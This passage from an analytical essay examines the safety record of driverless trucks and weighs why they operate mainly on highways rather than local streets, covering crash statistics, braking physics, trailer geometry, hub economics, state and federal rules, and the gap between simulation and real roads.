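To judge whether 370,000 miles is enough, one can ask how likely an average human-driven fleet would be to have a clean record over the same distance. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

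P(no crashes) = e^(−rn)

American heavy trucks drive roughly 300 billion miles a year and are in about half a million police-recorded crashes, or one every 600,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet with human drivers would go 370,000 miles without such a crash about 54 percent of the time. Aurora's trucks drive mostly on interstates, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so the figure for human drivers on the same routes is probably higher. Driving this far without a police-recorded crash is encouraging, but human drivers would often do the same.

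Deaths are much rarer. Kodiak AI cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that 5,472 people died in crashes involving heavy trucks in 2023, which is about one death for every 55 million miles. For a record without any deaths to rule out the human rate with 95 percent confidence, e^(−rn) has to fall to 0.05, which means that rn has to be about 3:

n = 3 × 55 million = 165 million miles

That is about 450 times the distance Aurora had reported by April. If the company runs 200 trucks and each drives 225,000 miles a year, as the Werner trucks are on course to do, the fleet would need more than three and a half years without a death to cover that distance.

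Counting crashes that police record could give an answer much sooner. The same calculation gives 1.8 million miles, which 200 trucks would drive in about two weeks. In practice it would take longer, because even a perfect driver sometimes gets hit, and a fleet with a few crashes needs more miles to show that its rate is low. The comparison would also have to use human-driven trucks on the same highways in similar weather.

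Supervised miles don't measure how safely the software would drive alone, because a safety driver may have prevented crashes that it would have caused. Kodiak's oilfield miles are hard to compare with public crash statistics, which mostly describe public roads. Kodiak also cites a score of 98 out of 100 from Nauto, a company that assesses commercial fleets, but that score rates risk rather than counting crashes.

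Outside groups want more data than the companies publish. In October 2026, federal regulators allowed driverless trucks that stop on a highway shoulder to use warning lights on the cab instead of the triangles a driver would set out. The Truck Safety Coalition had objected that no such technology had ever been tried in interstate commerce with "such a scarcity of information", according to Land Line. That complaint is justified at least for rare and severe crashes, because the trucks have driven too few miles to show how often those happen.

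## Explanations for the split between highway and local driving

If trucks still need people on local streets because the software can't drive well enough there, the split between highway and local driving will last until the software improves. If the reason is money or law, the split could end sooner. The reasons companies began on highways may also differ from the reasons they have been slow to leave them.

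### Fewer surprises per mile

The usual explanation is that highways are simpler. All the traffic on one side of an interstate goes the same way, pedestrians are rare, and lanes, ramps and signs follow a national design. S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last mile delivery* (2025) describes freight routes as predictable and structured, unlike city taxi routes.

Simplicity matters because a company chooses the conditions its truck will drive in, known as the operational design domain, and has to show only that the truck is safe in them. The fewer kinds of road, weather and behaviour the domain contains, the fewer situations engineers have to anticipate and test. Moritz Rittstieg, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, says in Power Progress' *Street Smarts* (2026) that developers have narrowed their work to a few routes, usually in the American Southwest, where the weather,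 rules and daily operations suit them. Trucks have therefore succeeded on some of the easiest highways available.

But Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, argues that highways are hard for software even though people find them dull. What matters, in this view, is how bad the failures could be, and a truck at highway speed needs a long way to stop. The stopping distance is

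d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes take hold, and a is the rate at which the truck slows down. The table uses assumed values of half a second for t and 4 metres per second squared for a.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 5.6 m | 15.6 m | 21 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 14.5 m | 105.6 m | 120 m |

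The assumed braking is slightly gentler than the federal brake standard for new trucks, FMVSS 121, requires. A typical loaded three-axle tractor must stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 metres) on a dry test surface, an average deceleration of 4.7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the truck in the table would stop from 65 mph in about 104 metres. On a wet road where it could brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need about 183 metres.

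On a highway, the software has to recognise a stopped car or a closed lane more than 100 metres ahead, where it covers only a small part of the camera image. If the software fails, the collision is also worse. A truck at 65 mph has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as the same truck at 25 mph. A 36-tonne truck, which is about the usual American limit, has 18 times as much as a two-tonne car at the same speed.

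When driving software can't handle a situation on a city street, it can often just stop the vehicle, but a heavy truck that stops in the middle of an interstate may kill someone. Stopping in a city is still a nuisance, and sometimes a serious one. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one of those calls.

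Both sides of this argument can be right, because they concern different parts of one product:

harm per mile = difficult situations per mile × share mishandled × average harm

Suppose local streets produce 25 times as many difficult situations per mile as highways, and the software mishandles the same share in both places. Highways are then more dangerous per mile only if the average failure there does more than 25 times as much harm. Nobody has published these numbers for trucks, so nobody has established whether highways are generally easier or harder.

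### Waymo's order of expansion

Waymo started with city streets, which are supposed to be harder than freeways. It opened a driverless service to the public on city streets in Phoenix in 2020, but did not offer the public freeway rides until November 2025, when Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that the project had aimed at freeways since 2009, and called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

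Events in 2026 supported him. In May, Waymo paused freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). It returned to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

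California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city that had them but continued its usual service on city streets, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company gave no date for resuming freeway rides. It reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones.

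Paxton wrote in September that it was hard to find a car that would drive on a highway without a human supervisor aboard, and that only Tesla came close. He was wrong about Waymo, which had carried paying passengers on freeways for about six months before pausing in May, and resumed in July. But his broader point looks stronger after November than it did when he made it.

Even so, Waymo's history is weaker evidence about trucks than it seems, because the order in which robotaxi and trucking companies expanded depended partly on what they could sell. Nearly every taxi ride begins and ends on a city street, so a robotaxi that could drive only on freeways would have almost no customers. Waymo had to learn streets first whether or not they were easier. A trucking company can put depots next to highway ramps and sell long-distance hauling between them.

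The construction zones also suggest that a highway's uniform design is less of an advantage than it appears. Cones disrupt that uniformity by making both the painted lanes and the map wrong, while traffic still moves fast.

### Corners, docks and hand signals

Trucks have a difficulty on local roads that taxis do not. When a tractor pulls a trailer around a bend, the trailer's wheels follow a tighter curve than the tractor's. On a bend long enough for the trailer to settle into the turn, the radius of its path is roughly

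r = √(R² − L₁² − L₂²)

R is the radius of the path of the front wheels, L₁ is the distance from the front axle to the hitch, and L₂ is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axles. If R is 20 metres, L₁ is 5.5 metres and L₂ is 12.2 metres, then r, the radius of the path of the trailer's axles, is 14.9 metres. The trailer cuts the corner by about 5 metres, more than the width of a traffic lane. A car on the same curve cuts it by about 20 centimetres.

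At an ordinary street corner, a truck finishes turning before its trailer has moved that far inwards, but it still has to swing wide, often into a lane meant for other traffic. The software therefore has to judge whether an oncoming driver will wait and whether a cyclist has moved into the space beside the trailer.

Reversing is harder because errors grow. If the tractor backs up in a straight line with the trailer slightly out of line, the angle between them increases by a factor of about 2.7 every 12.2 metres. An error of 2 degrees becomes more than 5 degrees after 12.2 metres and nearly 15 after 24.4. The driver has to correct the angle continually and finish with the trailer squarely against a dock.

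This is a demanding control problem, but engineers know the equations well and the truck moves slowly. Paxton describes Westwell, a Shanghai company that builds autonomous trucks for ports, where the operator controls the layout and most of the traffic. Yards don't seem inherently too difficult for software. A customer's yard is harder because the customer decides where the trailers stand, and a guard may direct the truck by pointing.

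Even Waymo, the most experienced company, still has problems with hand signals. After the California ban, it filed two recalls, one of which concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo had already updated its software that month after a collision involving an officer directing traffic.

Local driving is harder when a truck must serve many different sites. Suppose its software can handle the nearby streets at 90 percent of customer sites, the entrance at 90 percent, and likewise the gate, the yard and the dock. If these are independent, it can handle all five at 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of sites, and can handle both ends of only 35 percent of trips. With hubs, the company chooses two sites and prepares the truck for those.

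Two developers of self-driving trucks, TuSimple and Torc, have treated short, known stretches of street as part of the trucks' job, so the split is not simply between highways and streets. IEEE Spectrum's *This Year, Autonomous Trucks Will Take to the Road* describes TuSimple's trucks as driving from one depot's driveway to another's, including the surface streets, on routes that are about 95 percent highway. Torc, which is owned mainly by Daimler Truck, plans for its software to drive on surface streets between hubs, while people at first drive the local trips within towns.

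Kodiak's trucks in the Permian Basin are a further exception. Lauren Harper, the company's chief of staff, says in Truck News' *The sophistication of autonomous driving in the Permian Basin* that the roads are narrow and two-way, have no lane lines, and shift too often to map in detail. She also says that people and cattle are around. Harper has an obvious interest in making the job sound difficult, but the trucks do run there without a driver, so an irregular road doesn't by itself make a human driver necessary.

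Several companies say that local driving is harder. Lior Ron, chief operating officer of Waabi, calls leaving the highway "the next level in terms of technical difficulty" in FreightWaves' *Beyond the highway*. In FleetOwner's *Autonomous trucking may be a whole new form of transportation* (2024), Sasko Cuklev of Volvo Autonomous Solutions says that using hubs would avoid the complexity of the first and last stretch. These are opinions from people who have worked on the problem, not measurements, and Ron's company sells the ability to drive on local roads.

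### How far a truck must go to pay

Highway freight also offers more money to a company that can remove the driver. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes 15 hours of driving, but a lone driver would need at least 25.5 hours with the required rest and breaks. The driverless truck therefore takes about 40 percent less time, though Jacobs gives the saving as about half.

Local deliveries have no overnight rest for automation to eliminate. If a driver spends half an hour on the road and two hours at the customer's site, even perfect driving software saves only the half hour, and someone else may have to do the work at the dock.

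Hubs bring costs of their own, though, for the two local drives and for swapping the trailer between trucks. If these extra costs come to F dollars per trip and the driverless truck saves s dollars per highway mile, the arrangement pays only when

distance > F / s

Ron puts the extra cost at $200 to $300 at each end. At $250 an end, F is $500. A truck that saves $1 a mile then needs 500 miles of highway to break even, and one that saves 50 cents a mile needs 1,000. Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles, so the truck would have to save more than $2 a mile. The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research group, has put the entire cost of running a truck at about $2.26 a mile. Cuklev called the Dallas to Houston route "almost too short" to make business sense.

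Other estimates also favour long trips, although they come from organisations with a stake in the answer. McKinsey, for example, sells advice to the kinds of company that would build or buy driverless trucks. Its paper *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* finds that hub-to-hub service is unlikely to be profitable on routes under 100 miles, and that routes of 200 to 400 miles will become profitable only as the technology gets cheaper. For routes over 1,500 miles, it projects a 42 percent lower cost per mile.

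Uber Freight's *Our new report examines the future of autonomous trucking* uses past prices to estimate that everyone involved could benefit on 80 percent of lanes (routes between a particular origin and destination) if the highway part costs $1 a mile, and on 40 percent if it costs $2. Uber Freight arranges freight and had partnerships with Waymo and Aurora, so it stood to gain if shippers believed in hubs. Ron, who founded Uber Freight and used to run it, now works for a company that avoids hubs. He expects hubs to carry only 5 to 15 percent of the future network.

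Academic researchers have a less direct stake in the split between highway and local driving, but they build it into their work. In *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues (2024) cite earlier estimates that hubs would save 22 to 40 percent, and develop a method for scheduling trucks across the United States. Their model assigns every first and last mile to a human driver, so it can't show whether software could drive those miles. It also compares hubs with direct trips on which the driver returns with an empty trailer. Lee and colleagues chose orders for which this happens, but savings would be smaller where drivers find a return load.

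It is not yet clear whether driverless trucks save money. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects them to become cheaper per mile than human-driven trucks in 2028. One company, Bot Auto, says its trucks are already cheaper on a route from Houston to Dallas. By the calculation above, that route is too short to save money, so Bot Auto may have much lower hub costs than Ron assumes, or may not be counting them.

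Money explains very well why companies start on highways, but not why they would stay there, because the cost of the handovers gives them a strong reason to drive to the customer's door. Ron calls hubs "crutches for autonomy" in Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment*, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, also says that trucks should go directly to customers' sites. McKinsey expects the move to direct delivery to take from 2027 to 2040. If local driving were as easy as highway driving, the companies would have little reason to wait so long.

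### Permits and warning triangles

In *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, Fong (2026) gives regulation as the first reason that trucks have lagged behind robotaxis. A taxi company can start in one city with favorable rules, but trucks cross state lines and face different rules in each state. A bill in Congress would replace the state rules with a single national framework.

That is a good reason for trucks to be slow in general, but it doesn't explain the split between highways and streets well, at least in Texas, where most of the driverless trucks are. A company there doesn't need separate permission to leave the interstate.

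California does treat some local roads differently. Until 28 April 2026, it barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from public roads. The new rules keep driverless heavy trucks off local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between hubs, warehouses, fuel stations or other non-residential sites. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the aim is to avoid unnecessary detours through sensitive areas, such as residential ones. A truck may still use a slow street to reach a warehouse, so the rule restricts home deliveries much more than ordinary freight.

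No company is close to testing that limit without a driver. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then 500,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Only 100,000 miles of each have to be in California, but Aurora had driven 440,000 miles on all its routes by June, according to Paxton, which is less than the second step alone requires.

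Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August, according to Dnistran's *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*. Kodiak AI (2026) confirms that its permit requires a safety driver behind the wheel. In September, Kodiak began hauling food about 225 miles from Fresno to Los Angeles, mostly by highway (The Trucker, *Kodiak AI, DTL Transport complete first autonomous trucking deliveries*). The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have sued the DMV over the new rules (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

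Another legal obstacle is a federal rule that assumes somebody is in the truck. When a truck breaks down, the driver has ten minutes to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, the furthest one goes about 200 feet (61 metres) behind the truck. A truck with an empty cab can't do this. Fong reports that one technology company called the rule the "one thing standing in their way". Regulators later allowed warning lights on the cab instead.

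This rule made driverless highway service harder, so it can't be why companies preferred highways. Aurora still began driverless trips well before regulators relaxed the rule.

The law has recently pushed in the opposite direction from what the split would suggest. The April rules let the DMV shrink a company's operational design domain by area, weather or type of road instead of cancelling its permit. The ban on Waymo driving on freeways appears to be a use of that power.

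### How developers use simulation

The reality gap could also explain the split if simulators reproduced highways well and local streets badly. Software would then pass its simulated tests for both but fail mainly on real local streets.

Truck developers usually combine simulation with recordings from real trucks, whereas Naik and colleagues trained their walking robot's policy entirely in a simulator. A safety driver also supervises the truck's software for a long time before developers consider removing the driver, so many errors that came from the simulator should show up during this supervised driving.

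In the simplest simulated test, engineers feed recorded camera, radar and lidar data to a new version of the software and check how it responds. This works only while the new version drives as the old one did. If it brakes the truck earlier, the car behind in the recording doesn't react, and the camera footage still shows the view from the truck's old position.

More advanced simulators generate new sensor data as the truck moves and let other vehicles react. *UniSim* (2023), by Yang and colleagues at Waabi, for example, rebuilt a scene from a single recorded drive. Engineers could then add or remove vehicles and produce the images and lidar readings the truck would have received.

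Waabi announced in 2025 that its simulator had reached 99.7 percent realism. It got this figure by comparing how its software drove a real truck with how the same software drove a digital copy in the same situation. This is the right kind of comparison because it measures how the simulator's errors affect driving, not just how convincing the images look. But Waabi did the measurement itself. And because most driving is uneventful, a simulator could score very highly on average and still be wrong about rare events, such as a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb.

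Aurora has emphasised the quantity of its simulated practice, saying that its software made more than two million left turns across oncoming traffic in simulation before attempting one on a real road. It also recreated 29 fatal crashes on the interstate between Dallas and Houston and concluded that its software would have avoided all of them. That conclusion depends on the simulated drivers responding as real drivers would have when the truck acted differently, and no road test can confirm it.

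### Simulating other road users

Those simulated drivers are a likely weak point on local streets, where a truck must negotiate with people more often than on a highway. Researchers can test them against recordings of real traffic. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), Montali and colleagues gave outside teams about one second of recorded traffic and asked them to simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The score measured how likely the simulations were to reproduce what the real cars, cyclists and pedestrians did, including their speeds, their distances from each other and whether they stayed on the road.

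No entry in the first contest scored as well as the recorded traffic would have. Later entries improved, but eight seconds is short. A truck at 65 mph travels about 230 metres in that time, while a truck waiting to turn across a busy street may have to deal with the same drivers for much longer.

Simplified traffic can also make driving software look better than it is. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner and colleagues (2023) tested planners in a simulator built from recordings of city driving. A planner based on simple rules for following a lane and keeping its distance from other cars did better than planners that had learned from human drivers. The simulated cars that reacted to traffic followed much the same rules for keeping their distance, which may have given the simple planner an advantage it would not have among real drivers.

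Simulation errors may also be larger on local streets because engineers have less real driving there to check the simulation against. Aurora's route from Dallas includes seven miles of surface streets in Houston, about 3 percent of the trip, so a fleet on that route records more than 30 highway miles for every street mile unless engineers deliberately collect more street data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the errors are actually larger on local streets.

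### Evidence from real roads

In some published experiments, driving policies that work in simulation fail outside it. Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, trained policies in a simulated town and loaded them onto a one-fifth-scale model truck. Policies that worked directly from camera images transferred poorly. A version that first reduced the image to road and not-road, and left the steering to a separate controller, drove the truck without further training. Osiński and colleagues (2019) transferred a policy trained mostly in simulation to a full-size car, also using a network that labelled the parts of the image.

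In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a car running the driving software Apollo with a pedestrian crossing in front of it, first in simulation and then on a test track. About 93 percent of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, while about 62 percent of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. The simulator was a useful but imperfect guide, and in this small set of tests it was too pessimistic more often than it was too optimistic.

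None of these experiments involved a heavy truck on a public street. There appears to be no published comparison in which one truck policy succeeded in simulated local driving and then failed on real local roads. Even that wouldn't be enough to explain the split. The performance gap would also have to be larger on local roads than on highways:

G_perf(local) > G_perf(highway)

To test this, a developer would have to publish simulated and real results for the same software on both highways and local roads. Developers probably have such data, since they record every time a supervisor takes over, but they have commercial reasons to keep it private.

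Waymo's freeway service offers the clearest recent sign of a gap between testing and reality. Waymo relies heavily on simulation, so the changes it made before returning to freeways in July had presumably passed simulated tests of construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the fixes apparently didn't solve the problem. The simulated zones may have been unrealistic, or the engineers may not have tested a closure like the one in November. Waymo has not said which happened, and only unrealistic simulation would be a reality gap.

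Ron claims the opposite, that simulation allows Waabi's trucks to leave the highway. Until those trucks reach customers without a driver, there is no more public evidence for this claim than for the idea that simulation keeps trucks on the highway.

### Which explanations carry the most weight?

Money best explains why self-driving trucks started on highways. It also explains why companies chose long routes, and why self-driving taxis, which use similar technology, started on streets. The simplicity of highways helped, mainly by letting companies choose a narrow domain and prepare for it thoroughly. But Waymo's trouble with construction zones is strong evidence that highway driving is not easy.

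Driverless trucks probably haven't moved on to local deliveries mainly because customer sites vary so much and a long trailer is hard to steer around people. The evidence for this is indirect: companies have a financial reason to deliver to the customer's door without a driver, but they mostly haven't done so, even in a state that allows it. The technology is also young, and some of the delay may only reflect the companies' choice to start with highways. The law seems to explain little of the delay in Texas, but somewhat more in California.

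The reality gap is a reasonable hypothesis for the split between highway and local driving, but almost no direct evidence from trucking supports it. The gap may make local driving harder to test, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

Waabi's and Aurora's plans should help show which explanation is better. If their trucks begin driverless trips to many customers soon after the highway service is established, business priorities mostly explain the split. If the companies keep supervisors on the local stretch for years while the highway fleet grows, difficulty is the better explanation.
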